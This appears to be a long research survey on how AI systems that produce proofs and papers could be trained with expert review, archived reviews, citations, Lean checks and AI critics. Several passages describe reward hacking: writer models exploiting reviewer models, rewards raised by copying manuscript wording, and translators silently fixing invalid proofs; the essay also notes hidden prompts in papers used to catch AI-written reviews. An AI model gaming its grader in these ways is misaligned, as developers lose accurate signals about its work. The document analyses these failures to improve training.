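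If a model keeps training while referees review its work, it may no longer make the mistakes they describe. Suppose, for illustration, that each week of training eliminates half of the kinds of mistake the model currently makes, and new kinds replace them. Reports that arrive after nine days would cover about 41% of the kinds it makes by then. That share would fall to 6% after four weeks and to almost zero after a year.

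An old review is also hard to use directly as a reward, because the model has changed since it wrote the reviewed output. A standard correction multiplies the reward's effect by the output's probability under the current model, divided by its probability when it was written. Models write in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and the ratio for a whole proof is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If each of 10,000 tokens has become just 0.1% less likely, the product is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000, and the review has almost no effect. If each has become 0.1% more likely, the product is about 22,000, and that one proof could dominate the update. Developers can limit such extreme weights, but the correction is then incomplete.

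A late report is still useful for training a proxy grader, because a false lemma stays false. But it won't contain examples of the newest mistakes, which a grader is most likely to overlook.

The exchange between referee and author causes some delay. Wiles could answer most of Katz's questions about his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem immediately. People who write papers with AI may not be able to answer questions about them as quickly. In November 2026, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that he warned his summary of Claude's part "might make zero sense", because he was not yet an expert in it. Referees could ask the model instead and get answers within minutes, but they would have to check those answers as carefully as the proof.

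### Who would agree to do it?

Companies already recruit strong mathematicians to produce training data. Park and Ustelbay, in *hillclimb*, describe a firm that has recruited International Mathematical Olympiad medallists and Lean specialists to design training tasks for AI laboratories. They say 85% of the people they compete for choose them over established rivals, and that they negotiated co-authorship for their mathematicians on a project with Nous Research. These are the founders' own claims, and their announcement gives no pay rates.

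An Olympiad medal is good evidence that someone can write or grade competition problems, but weak evidence that they know the literature on von Neumann algebras well enough to notice that a cited theorem doesn't exist. Most people who know that literature have university jobs, with their own teaching and research, so offering a higher fee may not get much more of their time.

It is hard to find public data on what AI laboratories pay specialists to review research. First Proof gave its referees modest research funding, and Si and colleagues paid $50 for a review that took just under an hour. Neither amount shows what it would cost to hire a leading specialist for several weeks a year.

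Credit may be worth more to academics than money. Journal referees usually remain anonymous, and their reports earn them no publications. Co-authorship, as in hillclimb's agreement, gives reviewers something to list on a CV. But a named reviewer might hesitate to publish harsh criticism of the company that pays them, and a mathematician might not want to share responsibility for a model that others misuse.

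Conflicts of interest further limit the supply of reviewers. First Proof required its problem authors to confirm that they would not work or consult for AI companies from March to September 2026. If developers adopted expert review widely, they would hire from the same small group of experts that independent tests depend on. In a subfield with five qualified specialists, a test like First Proof needs one to write a problem and three to referee the answers, which leaves one for all other work. First Proof accepts unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI and uses them partly to fund referees, though not to pay its editors or directors.

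Both experts and AI developers have material they want to keep confidential. First Proof's contributors could show their unpublished problems only to AI services that retain no data, so they couldn't try them beforehand on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which wasn't available on those terms. Referees also have reason to be careful, because a good report may explain how to repair a proof using an idea the referee was saving for a paper. Developers may not want outsiders to discuss an unreleased model's work. OpenAI's five physicists kept the Yang–Mills manuscript private for about a month, and the Columbia blog post complains that this prevented other experts from challenging the company's claims.

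Some mathematicians now object to cooperating at all. The Association for Human Mathematics responded to the 722 manuscripts by asking mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. More than 8,000 people had already signed a joint statement criticising the company for rushing to announce the Navier–Stokes result without writing it up properly or citing earlier work. Most of these complaints concern the way OpenAI publishes results, so a developer that published more carefully might face less resistance. Michael Douglas of Harvard, by contrast, welcomed the October release as the start of a new era, and 30 specialists agreed to referee for First Proof.

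Specialists might also reasonably refuse to train a system that could replace them. Kolda does not expect AI to replace mathematicians, because she thinks their main contribution is judgement about which questions to ask and which theorems to prove. But a referee who explains why a result matters puts that judgement into writing, and a developer would collect the report to teach a model that judgement. If many specialists refused for this reason, those who agreed to review might be unusually sympathetic to AI. Nobody seems to have tested whether that would make their verdicts more lenient.

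### Did the referee do the reading?

A referee facing ten hours of difficult reading can now get a plausible report from a language model in minutes. Conference organisers have begun to look for AI-written reviews. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) reported in July that hidden prompts had caught some at a conference. A hidden prompt is text in a paper that a person doesn't notice but a language model does, such as an instruction to include an unusual phrase in the review. This catches reviewers who give a model the whole file and copy its output, but probably not those who ask about one lemma at a time or rewrite the model's report.

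Such a report is a poor substitute for an expert's opinion when a journal receives it. In training, it can do lasting damage because the proxy grader learns to imitate it. The developer would pay a specialist's fee for an AI's judgement and record it as human. If the AI that wrote the reports had also influenced the policy's training, the reports might miss the mistakes the policy makes most often.

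A developer can test whether referees are making an effort by planting proofs with known errors among the real ones. Suppose that careful referees miss a planted error 30% of the time and careless ones miss it 90% of the time. A single miss is weak evidence of carelessness, but three in a row are strong evidence, because they have a probability of 2.7% for a careful referee and 73% for a careless one. If one proof in twenty contains a planted error, though, a referee will meet the third one only after about 60 reviews, which takes three years at a day per review and 20 days a year. Planting more errors would give an answer sooner, but referees would spend more of their time on proofs that the developer already understands. A referee who relies on AI might also pass the test, if the AI detects the planted errors.

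Another option is to have a second specialist review a random sample of the same outputs. For this to deter a careless referee, the expected loss has to be greater than what they gain by skipping the work:

chance of a second review × chance that it exposes the referee × penalty > gain from not reading

Suppose a referee earns $800 for a day's review and values the time saved by using AI at $750. If one review in ten gets a second reader, who exposes a careless report half the time, the penalty has to exceed $15,000, or about 19 fees, to deter the referee. Withholding one payment is far too little, but the prospect of losing a long, well-paid contract or a good reputation in a small field might be enough. Exposure is also uncertain because, as the studies of peer review show, honest specialists often disagree and miss different errors.

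### Paying referees by comparing their reports

Peer prediction is a method from economics for rewarding honest answers when nobody can check them. It pays each person according to how their answer relates to other people's. Qiu, Carroll and Allen introduce the idea with a puzzle in a conference presentation of *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. A circle of radius 1 rolls around the outside of a circle of radius 3. How many times does it turn before it returns to its starting point?

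Most people answer 3, the ratio of the radii. The correct answer is 4, because the centre of the small circle travels around a circle of radius 4. People who know this can usually predict that others will say 3, but people who say 3 rarely expect anyone to say 4. An organiser who knows no geometry could therefore identify the stronger solvers by asking everyone to give their own answer and predict other people's.

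That works only if people answer honestly. If the organiser paid them for predicting others and for being hard to predict, they could earn more by answering at random and then predicting honestly. Qiu and colleagues therefore consider a second scheme, in which a third person or model predicts one participant's report after seeing another's. Each participant earns more if their report helps predict the other's.

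Here is how this could work for two referees, A and B, with invented numbers. Half of the proofs are flawed, and a careful referee reaches the right verdict 80% of the time, independently of the other. Both are right with probability 0.64 and both are wrong with probability 0.04, so they agree 68% of the time. Before seeing A's verdict, the predictor gives B a 50% chance of saying "flawed". If A says "flawed", the chance rises to 68%. Once B reports, A earns:

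log₂(probability of B's verdict after seeing A's / probability before)

That is log₂(0.68/0.5), or 0.44, if they agree, and log₂(0.32/0.5), or −0.64, if they don't. Adding a fixed fee can keep the total positive.

| What A does | Chance of agreeing with B | A's average payment |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the proof carefully, as B does | 68% | 0.10 |
| Guesses, or always gives the same verdict | 50% | −0.10 |
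| Uses the same AI model as B for the verdict | 95% | 0.39 |
| Reports an error that nine in ten referees miss | 10% | −0.54 |
| Finds the same error and says nothing | 90% | 0.33 |

In the first two rows, careful reading pays better than guessing, as the scheme intends, even though nobody knows which proofs are correct. But in the third row, referees earn about four times as much if they both hand the work to the same AI model, even if they didn't plan it together and however often the model is wrong.

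The last two rows are worse for expert review. A referee who finds a subtle error knows that B has probably missed it, and earns more by keeping quiet. A predictor given the whole report could avoid the penalty, because the report would show that A had noticed something unusual. But the referee would still gain nothing from disclosing the error if nobody else had related information. Qiu and colleagues recognise this problem and the risk of collusion. They suggest a large and varied group, so that participants can never be sure they are the only ones to know something, but they regard this as a heuristic, not a robust solution.

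The theory also assumes that participants share the same starting beliefs and update them perfectly. Pure and applied mathematicians who disagree about how much a proof may leave out don't fit that assumption. A developer also can't assemble a large and varied group in a subfield with five qualified referees.

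## Can the reviews that science already produces take their place?

Many of the reviews that specialists have already written are free to download. ICLR, for example, publishes its reviewers' reports and scores on the website OpenReview, under a licence that lets anyone copy and adapt them. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) lists one dataset of 142,324 reviews of 37,403 papers. Commissioning that many reviews would take about 125,000 hours and cost $7.1 million at the rates in the study by Si and colleagues, which were 52.5 minutes and $50 per review. Citation counts are also free and cover far more papers. If a proxy grader could learn from these records, a developer might not need new reviews.

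### A reviewer model trained on past reviews

*CycleResearcher* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes two models. The researchers trained the first, CycleReviewer, on the reviews of 4,189 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024. It reviews each paper in the role of several reviewers, from the harshest to the most favourable, and their average score is the reward. They trained the second, CycleResearcher, to write papers using 12,696 accepted ones. They then had it write three papers from each of a set of reference lists, and trained it to make the highest-scoring paper more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely. They repeated this over several rounds.

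The CycleReviewer study reports that the model's error in predicting scores was 26.89% lower than an individual reviewer's. Since nobody knows a paper's true score, the study set one reviewer aside, used the average of the other reviewers' scores as the target, and measured how far the reviewer and the model each were from it. The average errors in the study's results table, 1.16 points for the reviewer and 0.92 for the model, give a smaller reduction of about 21%.

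A model can win this comparison without being a good judge, because one reviewer's score contains random error that a prediction can avoid. Suppose that quality accounts for 0.34 of the variance in scores, as Bornmann and colleagues' average suggests, and independent error for 0.66. The average of two other reviewers then has an error variance of 0.33, so the expected squared errors are:

- individual reviewer: 0.66 + 0.33 = 0.99
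- program that gives every paper the overall average score: 0.34 + 0.33 = 0.67

The program's squared error is about a third lower, although it hasn't read any of the papers. CycleReviewer's squared error was 39% lower than the individual reviewers' (1.43 against 2.34). CycleReviewer did learn something about the papers, because it correctly predicted 74% of ICLR's decisions, while general-purpose models predicted only about half. But the 39% figure measures agreement with other reviewers, and much of the advantage could come from averaging.

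The next table compares CycleReviewer's scores with human ones. The accepted papers in the two columns come from different collections, so the first row is only a rough comparison.

| Papers | CycleReviewer's average score | Human reviewers' average score |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted conference papers | 5.69 | 6.4 |
| AI Scientist, an earlier system | 4.31 | 3.6 |
| CycleResearcher, smallest version | 5.36 | Not measured |
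| The same, best of 100 attempts | 7.02 | 4.8 |

Training against CycleReviewer raised the smallest writer model's score from 5.12 to 5.36, slightly above the 5.24 it gave human preprints. Choosing the best of 100 attempts raised the score to 7.02, well above the score for accepted papers. But three language-processing specialists, who each read ten of the selected papers, gave them 4.8 on average, below the 5.5 for an ordinary ICLR submission. This looks like over-optimisation, though the specialists didn't score any unselected papers, so it's unclear whether selection improved quality a little or made it worse.

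The experimental results in these papers were also made up. Weng and colleagues say they had the model invent them to speed up training. Conference reviewers normally assume that authors ran the experiments they describe, so a model that imitates these reviewers will probably score papers as if the experiments were run. It would then reward a policy for reporting convincing results, whether or not anyone had obtained them. Weng and colleagues warn that the writer could learn to exploit the reviewer because the two models were not updated together, and they leave that to future work.

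*AlphaResearch* (2025) uses the same kind of archive to filter research ideas. Its reward model learned to predict a paper's average ICLR rating from the abstract alone, so it can't penalise flaws that appear only later in the paper.

### Models trained to write better reviews

A developer could also train the reviewer itself by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for good reviews. Taechoyotin and Acuna (2025) did this in *REMOR*, starting from a 7-billion-parameter model and reviews from ICLR 2017 to 2020. Eight of the reward's nine parts depend on how many of a review's sentences contain criticism, examples, praise, suggestions, or remarks on importance, methods, results or presentation. The ninth is METEOR, which measures how much the review's wording overlaps with the manuscript's.

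One version, REMOR-U, weights all nine parts equally. Its total reward rose from 1.32 before any training to 3.88, and both versions scored more than twice as high as human reviews. However, none of the nine parts checks whether a criticism is correct. "Lemma 2 is false" counts as criticism even if the lemma is true. Taechoyotin and Acuna found the best AI and human reviews comparable in quality, and saw the main benefit as avoiding the many poor reviews that people write.

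For the other version, REMOR-H, Taechoyotin and Acuna estimated the weights from people's choices between pairs of reviews. METEOR received 8.67 of the 9 points, suggestions 0.16 and importance 0.11, while the other six parts, including criticism, got the minimum of 0.01 each. METEOR scores peaked at only around 0.1, so METEOR has less influence than its weight implies, but it still dominates the reward. A policy can raise its METEOR score by repeating the manuscript, and they point out that a perfect score would require an excessively long review containing everything in the paper. They found that REMOR-U, with its equal weights, gave more substantive feedback.

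Their successor system, described in *REM-CTX* (Taechoyotin and Acuna, 2026), adds outside information. Claude Sonnet 4 describes the paper's figures, and another AI-based procedure searches the literature and assesses novelty. The new reward is:

reward = nine quality parts + figure agreement + novelty agreement + format

Each agreement score is the share of the review's relevant sentences that are consistent with the supplied information. If four sentences discuss novelty and three agree with the supplied assessment, the score is 0.75. If no sentence discusses novelty, the score is 0. A reviewer who correctly disputes a mistaken novelty assessment therefore loses reward.

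On 234 papers from computer science, biology and the physical sciences, REM-CTX had the highest total quality score of the seven systems compared, but systems built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher for criticism and suggestions. During training, the criticism score tended to fall as agreement with the novelty assessment rose. This is a problem for a proxy grader, which is used mainly to find flaws.

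Other reward models for scientific writing take their criteria from the prompt. Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to grade related-work sections and reviews against the written criteria it is given. The first stage of training rewarded the model for giving the known correct score. The second had it reconsider its reasoning, with the largest reward for correcting a wrong score and the largest penalty for abandoning a right one. The models outperformed the baselines even on tasks left out of training, such as judging revisions to a paragraph. They also showed reward hacking by writing only about the scoring criteria, so Şahinuç and colleagues penalized responses that were too short or too long. The criteria include whether a review is specific and gives the authors something to act on. A developer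 could use such a model to remove vague reports from an archive, but the specific reports that remain could still be mistaken.

### Citations as a reward

Citations reflect the choices of many researchers over several years, so they depend less on which few people happened to review a paper. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) use them for a method they call Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback. They assembled 720,341 pairs of papers from the same subfield and about the same date. The more cited paper in each pair led by at least eight citations and by at least 30% of its own count. A paper with 20 citations could be paired with one that had 12, but not with one that had 15.

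A model called Scientific Judge reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, reasons about them, and receives a reward of 1 for picking the more cited paper and 0 otherwise. The table gives the accuracy of the version based on Qwen3-30B. An answer counts as correct only if the model picks the same paper when the order of the papers is reversed.

| Test pairs | Before training | After training |
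|---|---|---|
| Papers published through 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers published in 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| ICLR submissions, compared by review score | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Biology preprints | 65.0% | 70.6% |

On the first test, GPT-5.4 scored 81.6%. Training also helped when both papers came from the same computer scientist, so the judge's improvement did not come only from recognising famous authors and institutions.

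The ICLR result suggests that a judge trained on citations may be able to stand in for reviewers when papers differ widely in quality. The test used papers from the top and bottom tenths of each year's ratings, with a median gap of 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. In training, a grader has to rank several outputs that one policy wrote for the same prompt, and these are likely to be much closer in quality.

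Tong and colleagues then used the smaller, Qwen3-4B version of the judge to train an idea generator, Scientific Thinker. Given the title and abstract of a highly cited paper, it writes eight follow-up ideas, each as a new title and abstract. The judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is its share of wins. A panel of three language models preferred the trained 30B generator's ideas to the original model's in 81.5% of cases.

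The judge's citation training explains only part of that improvement. When Tong and colleagues used the same judge without citation training, the resulting generator still won 73.0% of the time. The panel, like the judge, predicted which of two papers would have more citations, so its verdict is not an independent test of whether the ideas are good. The panel picks the more cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time, but those papers' abstracts summarise completed work, and this accuracy may not carry over to the generator's abstracts, which describe studies that nobody has done.

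Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation relies on language models and that no one has tested the ideas experimentally. They add that citations miss papers whose influence comes late, that their controls can't remove every bias, and that the judge works from little more than titles and abstracts. The lack of experiments is the most serious of these limitations, because AI ideas in the study by Si and colleagues lost their lead once researchers carried them out. For proofs, though, the restriction to abstracts is worse. The proof with the false lemma on page four could have the same abstract as a correct proof, so the judge couldn't tell them apart.

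### What the archives leave out

A paper's review scores often don't match its citation count. *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.14 between human review scores and citations after five years. Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, found a correlation of 0.49 among machine learning papers that were rejected and later published. They raised the correlation to 0.78 by training an AI reviewer to predict citations instead of reviewers' opinions. A developer who made the same change would reward a policy for different papers, but still not for being right, because a false result in a busy field can attract many citations, including some from the papers that refute it.

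Planted errors are a more direct test of whether a grader notices mistakes. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) inserted 357 errors into 30 recent preprints in astrophysics and machine learning. They measured how many of the errors twelve AI reviewing systems each caught, and how often each system raised false alarms on clean copies. A developer could give the same test to a grader trained on archived reviews. If the grader scored the altered papers as highly as the originals, its scores would not reflect the errors, even if it predicted review scores accurately.

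The archives also cover some fields poorly. Weng and colleagues focused on machine learning because it has plenty of public papers and reviews, and they say other fields would need their own training data. Mathematics journals usually keep referees' reports confidential. Tong and colleagues' dataset includes 32,182 pairs of mathematics papers, but it records only which paper in each pair had more citations.

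Even in machine learning, almost all the archived reviews are of papers by people, whose mistakes differ from those of AI systems. The AI-written proofs in First Proof were often meticulous about easy steps and vague about the hardest one. A grader that has rarely seen this combination may take the careful routine work as a sign of competence. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) identifies a related gap in the published literature, where more than 85% of results are positive. It proposes that seeing more failures would make AI reviewers better at finding errors, but notes that this is untested. ICLR's archive partly fills the gap because it includes rejected submissions, but their mistakes are mostly the kind people make.

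Newer archives are also more likely to contain reviews written by AI. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* cites an analysis that flagged 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-generated. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026) cites an earlier estimate that 6.5% to 16.9% of the review text at major AI conferences came from AI, and warns that detection tools often mistake human writing for AI. Using only older reviews would avoid most of this problem, but the grader would then have less information about current methods and judge novelty less accurately.

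Matching a review to the wrong version of a paper can add further errors. ICLR lets authors revise their papers while the reviewers' objections are still under discussion, so *ProReviewer* (2026) pairs each review and its initial score with the version first submitted. A grader trained on the final versions instead would learn to report faults that the authors had already fixed. Some of the original objections were wrong in any case, as Ryu and colleagues found.

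### Archived reviews as a starting point

The best argument for archives is that they could prepare a grader for expert review rather than replace expert review. Ye and Benton estimated that a grader needs between 1,000 and 10,000 reviews before training starts. An archive can easily supply that many, and the grader would learn from them what a review looks like and which faults reviewers commonly report. Specialists would then review only the policy's outputs, to correct the archive's errors and fill its gaps.

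No one appears to have published a test of this combination. *TIGER* (2026) comes closest. It trains a reward model on researchers' annotations of candidate ideas, then uses that model to train an idea generator. This shows how fresh feedback can be used, but not how much of it an archive of existing reviews could replace.

The saving may not be large. When Aggarwal and colleagues trained a grader on answers from models other than the policy, the policy ended up slightly worse than with an untrained grader. Papers by people probably differ from a policy's outputs even more than other models' answers do. The fresh reviews could also have little influence if the developer just added them to the archive, since 1,500 new reports would make up about 1% of a collection of 142,324. The developer would do better to train on the archive first and the new reports afterwards, or to give the new reports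 much more weight.

A fair experiment would first train one of two graders on an archive of existing reviews, then train both on the same new reports. Experts would then judge the policies trained with each grader. Machine learning papers and research plans are the obvious place to try this, because their archives are large. For proofs, a developer would first have to persuade journals and referees to release confidential reports.

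## What can extend the reach of an expert reviewer?

Specialists still have to review some of the policy's latest work, however large an archive the proxy grader has learned from. Other kinds of help can let them review more in the same time. A proof checker can verify the steps of a proof, an AI critic can point a referee to suspected errors, and several specialists can each judge only the parts in their own field.

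### What a Lean check guarantees

Before Lean can check a theorem and its proof, someone has to translate both from ordinary language. *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) sets out four requirements for the translation.

| Requirement | Meaning | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Type-correctness | Lean accepts every definition and step | Lean |
| Completeness | The proof contains no placeholders for missing steps | Lean |
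| Semantic correctness | The formal theorem says exactly what the written one says | A judge |
| Proof faithfulness | The formal proof follows the written argument | A judge |

If a proof meets the first two requirements, the formal theorem follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions in the file, no matter how long the argument is or who wrote it. Checking the other two means comparing code with ordinary language. No algorithm can settle that comparison in every case, so a person or a model has to judge it.

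A single wrong definition can make a checked proof worthless. Suppose a paper claims that a family F of functions is uniformly bounded, and the translator has to define that term in Lean:

- **Intended definition:** there is a number M such that |f(x)| ≤ M for every f in F and every x.
- **Mistranslation:** for every f in F there is a number M such that |f(x)| ≤ M for every x.

The mistranslation lets M depend on f, which is the same error as in the false lemma on page four. Suppose F contains the constant functions 1, 2, 3 and so on. The claim that F is uniformly bounded is false under the intended definition, because M would have to be at least as large as every whole number. But the mistranslated claim can be proved in one line by choosing M = n for the function that always equals n. Lean accepts this proof, so the file contains a checked theorem called "F is uniformly bounded".

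Lean might still expose the mistake if a later step needed the common bound. Pages five to ten of the flawed proof use a single M for the whole family, and Lean would reject the first line that derived this M from the wrong definition. But if the boundedness claim is the paper's final theorem, no later step needs the common bound, so Lean would not expose the mistake. A referee therefore has to read the final statement and every definition it depends on, even if nobody reads the proof.

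### How well machines translate research

Automatic formalisation of research mathematics was improving quickly in late 2026, but its results still needed checking. Jana and colleagues cite ShadowBench, a set of 178 research-level examples, on which the best agent produced code that Lean accepted for 61.8% of the statements, but only 11.2% had the right meaning. A developer who relied on Lean's acceptance alone would have been wrong about most of the accepted translations. On ArXivLean, a set of 41 theorems from recent research, no model proves more than 20%.

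Claude used six billion output tokens to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians supplied the Lean statements it had to prove, so it couldn't change what the theorem meant. An expert review that Jana and colleagues cite found Claude good at repairing individual proofs but poor at writing definitions, the part a referee has to read.

Their own system, AIProver, combines an open model with 119 billion parameters and a harness that developed alongside it during training. They tested it on 771 theorems and proofs with no public Lean version, taken from a textbook and from the library of Mizar, an older proof checker. The next table shows how often at least one of four attempts was semantically correct.

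| System | Success within four attempts |
|---|---|
| Leanstral-1.5, the model AIProver started from | 15.7% |
| AIProver | 36.7% |
| Codex | 34.1% |
| Codex with AIProver's help | 62.4% |
| Claude Code | 41.9% |
| Claude Code with AIProver's help | 79.8% |

An attempt with Claude Code and AIProver costs $1.55, so four cost about $6. Reviewing a First Proof solution would cost about $1,200 at the rate assumed earlier. Formalisation is therefore cheap enough to try on many proofs, although research proofs may well be longer than those in the test. The test also used theorems that were already established, while a policy's new proof may be wrong. The score counts a success if any of the four attempts is right, so someone still has to work out which one is right.

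A failed attempt to translate a proof into Lean is weak evidence against the proof. The proof may be wrong, but it may also rely on concepts that nobody has added to Lean's library, or the translator may have got stuck. A successful translation can also mislead. On FaithformBench, another test that Jana and colleagues cite, models often silently corrected invalid steps while translating. The Lean proof is then sound even though the written one isn't, and rewarding the policy would reinforce its faulty argument.

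### Lean as a source of reward

When the developer supplies the formal theorem, Lean's check of the proof can serve as the policy's reward, so no expert has to read the proof. Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026) describe this signal in *FormalRewardBench* as cheap and perfectly accurate, but sparse, because partial progress earns no reward.

Lean's error messages can also show where a proof first fails. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) split each proof into tactics, the individual commands that make it up. If a ten-tactic proof first goes wrong at the fourth, tactics one to three get one reward and tactics four to ten get another, because everything after the error depends on an invalid step. They add these rewards to the usual advantage for the whole proof. Lean produces the necessary information whenever it checks a proof, so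 no referee has to mark the steps.

The gains were modest. With 64 attempts per problem, a 7-billion-parameter prover improved from 56.7% to 59.2% on the competition problems in MiniF2F, but stayed at about 19% on ProofNet. Lean also doesn't check whether a valid step brings the proof closer to its goal, so large rewards for valid steps could still encourage unnecessary steps.

If the policy writes the theorem as well as the proof, the easiest way to earn Lean's approval may be to prove something trivial. Jana and colleagues therefore include the meaning of the theorem in AIProver's reward. With s as the score for semantic correctness (0, 0.5 or 1), the rewards are:

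- code that Lean rejects: 0.05
- incomplete proof: 0.15 + 0.35s
- complete proof, theorem not fully correct: 0.30 + 0.60s
- complete proof of the correct theorem: between 0.90 and 1

The reward is 0.30 for a complete proof of an entirely wrong theorem and 0.50 for an unfinished proof of the right one, which favors keeping the intended theorem even when the policy can't finish the proof. However, the developers had a reference translation for each training example, and nobody has one for a theorem that a policy has just generated. The reward also leaves out proof faithfulness because Jana and colleagues know of no reliable automatic check for it.

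A language model can't yet replace the proof checker as judge. Ulusan and colleagues paired 250 correct Lean proofs with wrong ones and asked models to pick the correct proof. They showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer only if the model picked the correct proof both times, so random guessing would succeed about 25% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5, no longer a recent model, scored 59.8%. The best specialised theorem prover scored 24.4%, so training a model to write proofs evidently does not make it good at recognising bad ones.

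### What a checked proof leaves to the referee

Several cases from First Proof suggest how a formal proof would change a referee's work. Lean would have rejected the UCLA harness's false comparison theorem and the step in ChatGPT's attempt at Problem 5 that replaced "every" starting state with "almost every".

A referee who receives a proof checked in Lean still has to ask whether the theorem is the intended one, whether someone has already proved it, whether it matters, and whether a mathematician can learn something from the text. A Lean check would not have flagged ProofCouncil's proof in Problem 2, which followed Richard Schwartz's paper line by line without citing it, or the 50 answers in which Aletheia solved a problem that Erdős hadn't meant to ask. For those of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts that came with Lean proofs, answering these questions was most of the remaining work.

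Judging whether a mathematical result matters can take a long time, but it requires a different kind of reading from checking the proof. A number theorist can do it from the statement of the result and a sketch of the argument, without spending ten hours looking for an error. Formal proof doesn't help with research plans or experiments, because a proof checker can't establish that an experiment is worth running or that its data are sound.

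### When an AI critic reads first

An AI critic is a model that looks for errors and explains them in writing. Unlike a proof checker, it can read a plan, an experiment or an ordinary mathematical proof. A referee can go straight to the passages the critic flags, which saves time if the real errors are there.

Suppose a referee who reads a flawed proof for ten hours finds the fatal error 70% of the time. A critic lists five suspected errors for each proof, which the referee can check in two and a half hours, and the list includes the fatal error half the time. If the referee always recognises it there, ten hours is enough to check the lists for four flawed proofs and expose two of them on average, compared with 0.7 from reading one proof in full.

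The critic's lists do better in this example, but training will favour the kinds of error that the critic misses, however careful the referee is. If the referee checks the list and also reads the whole proof, and the referee and critic miss errors independently, the chance of finding the error rises to 85%, but the referee no longer saves time. A developer could use lists for most outputs and have referees read a random sample in full to find out what the critic misses.

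OpenAI tested this kind of help in 2024 with a model called CriticGPT. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) write that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. They also mention a trade-off between comprehensive critiques and invented problems. A critic that reports more suspicions will find more real errors, but the referee has to spend time dismissing the false alarms.

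### What 45 scientists thought of AI reviews

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence about specialists' work. In this study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and from three AI agents, which could open supplementary files and code and search the web. For each criticism, a scientist with matching expertise judged whether it was correct. If it was, the scientist rated its significance from 0 to 2 and, if it was at least marginally significant, judged the evidence for it.

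| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance | Enough evidence | Correct, highly significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

About one in seven of GPT-5.2's criticisms was wrong or unclear, compared with one in thirteen of the best human reviewer's. But GPT-5.2's correct criticisms mattered more, and it is the only one of the three models whose lead over the best human in the last column is statistically significant.

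The AI reviewers could raise at most five points per paper, while human reviewers averaged almost nine. Kim and colleagues regard the limit as a stricter standard for the AI, but it may equally have helped, because it let the AI reviewers leave out their weaker points. All the papers were eventually published, so the study doesn't show how well any of the reviewers recognise a paper with a fatal flaw, which is the judgement that matters most for a proof.

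What the AI reviewers missed matters more to a developer who wants to save expert time. Together, the three models commented on the same part of the paper as 83% of the human criticisms, but matched only 46% of the criticisms themselves. That share rose to 59% among the human criticisms that met every standard in the last column. A referee who checked only the items on the AI lists would have missed about four in ten of the best points that other humans raised.

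Of the AI criticisms, 26% matched nothing in the human reviews, and the scientists judged about 82% of these correct. An AI reviewer therefore adds something to a human panel, but a second one adds less, because pairs of criticisms from two different models made the same point 21% of the time, compared with about 3% for pairs from two human reviewers. Three models used as independent referees would mostly repeat the same criticisms.

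The scientists' comments help explain both results. Their most common complaint was that the AI didn't know what was normal in the field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for omitting details needed to reproduce its analysis, but the experts at CERN keep that material internally and nobody expects it in a paper. The AI reviewers also made excessive demands, and sometimes reported that something was missing when it was there. Claude Opus 4.5 faulted an air-pollution study for ignoring a known bias, although the paper included an equation and several lines on correcting it.

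The AI reviewers were most useful for laborious checks of statistics and code. One scientist was impressed that GPT-5.2 had compared a paper's equations with its code, a check the scientist admitted to not doing regularly because it takes so long.

The scientists didn't always agree with each other either. When two of them judged the same criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct 85.8% of the time. But most criticisms were correct, so two people who nearly always answered "correct" would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was only 0.28. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to such lopsided answers and came to 0.82. The scientists agreed on significance just 59.9% of the time, so specialists may differ over which of a critic's points deserve attention.

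Newer models haven't clearly closed the gap. On a benchmark that Kim and colleagues built from the same data, Claude Opus 4.7 raised 39% of the best human criticisms and Claude Opus 4.5 raised 38%. GPT-5.4 raised only 27%, although an AI judge rated 94% of GPT-5.4's points correct, highly significant and well supported. When it could list up to 15 points instead of five, it raised 42% and the quality of its points did not fall. A limit on how many points a critic lists can therefore be too strict.

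### Can a critic explain the flaw it detects?

A critic that correctly calls a proof wrong but gives the wrong reason directs the referee to the wrong part of the proof. To test for this problem, researchers need flawed solutions in which an expert has already identified the error. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) assembled five collections of such solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. They measured separately whether a model could tell a flawed solution from a correct one, and whether its account of the error matched the expert's.

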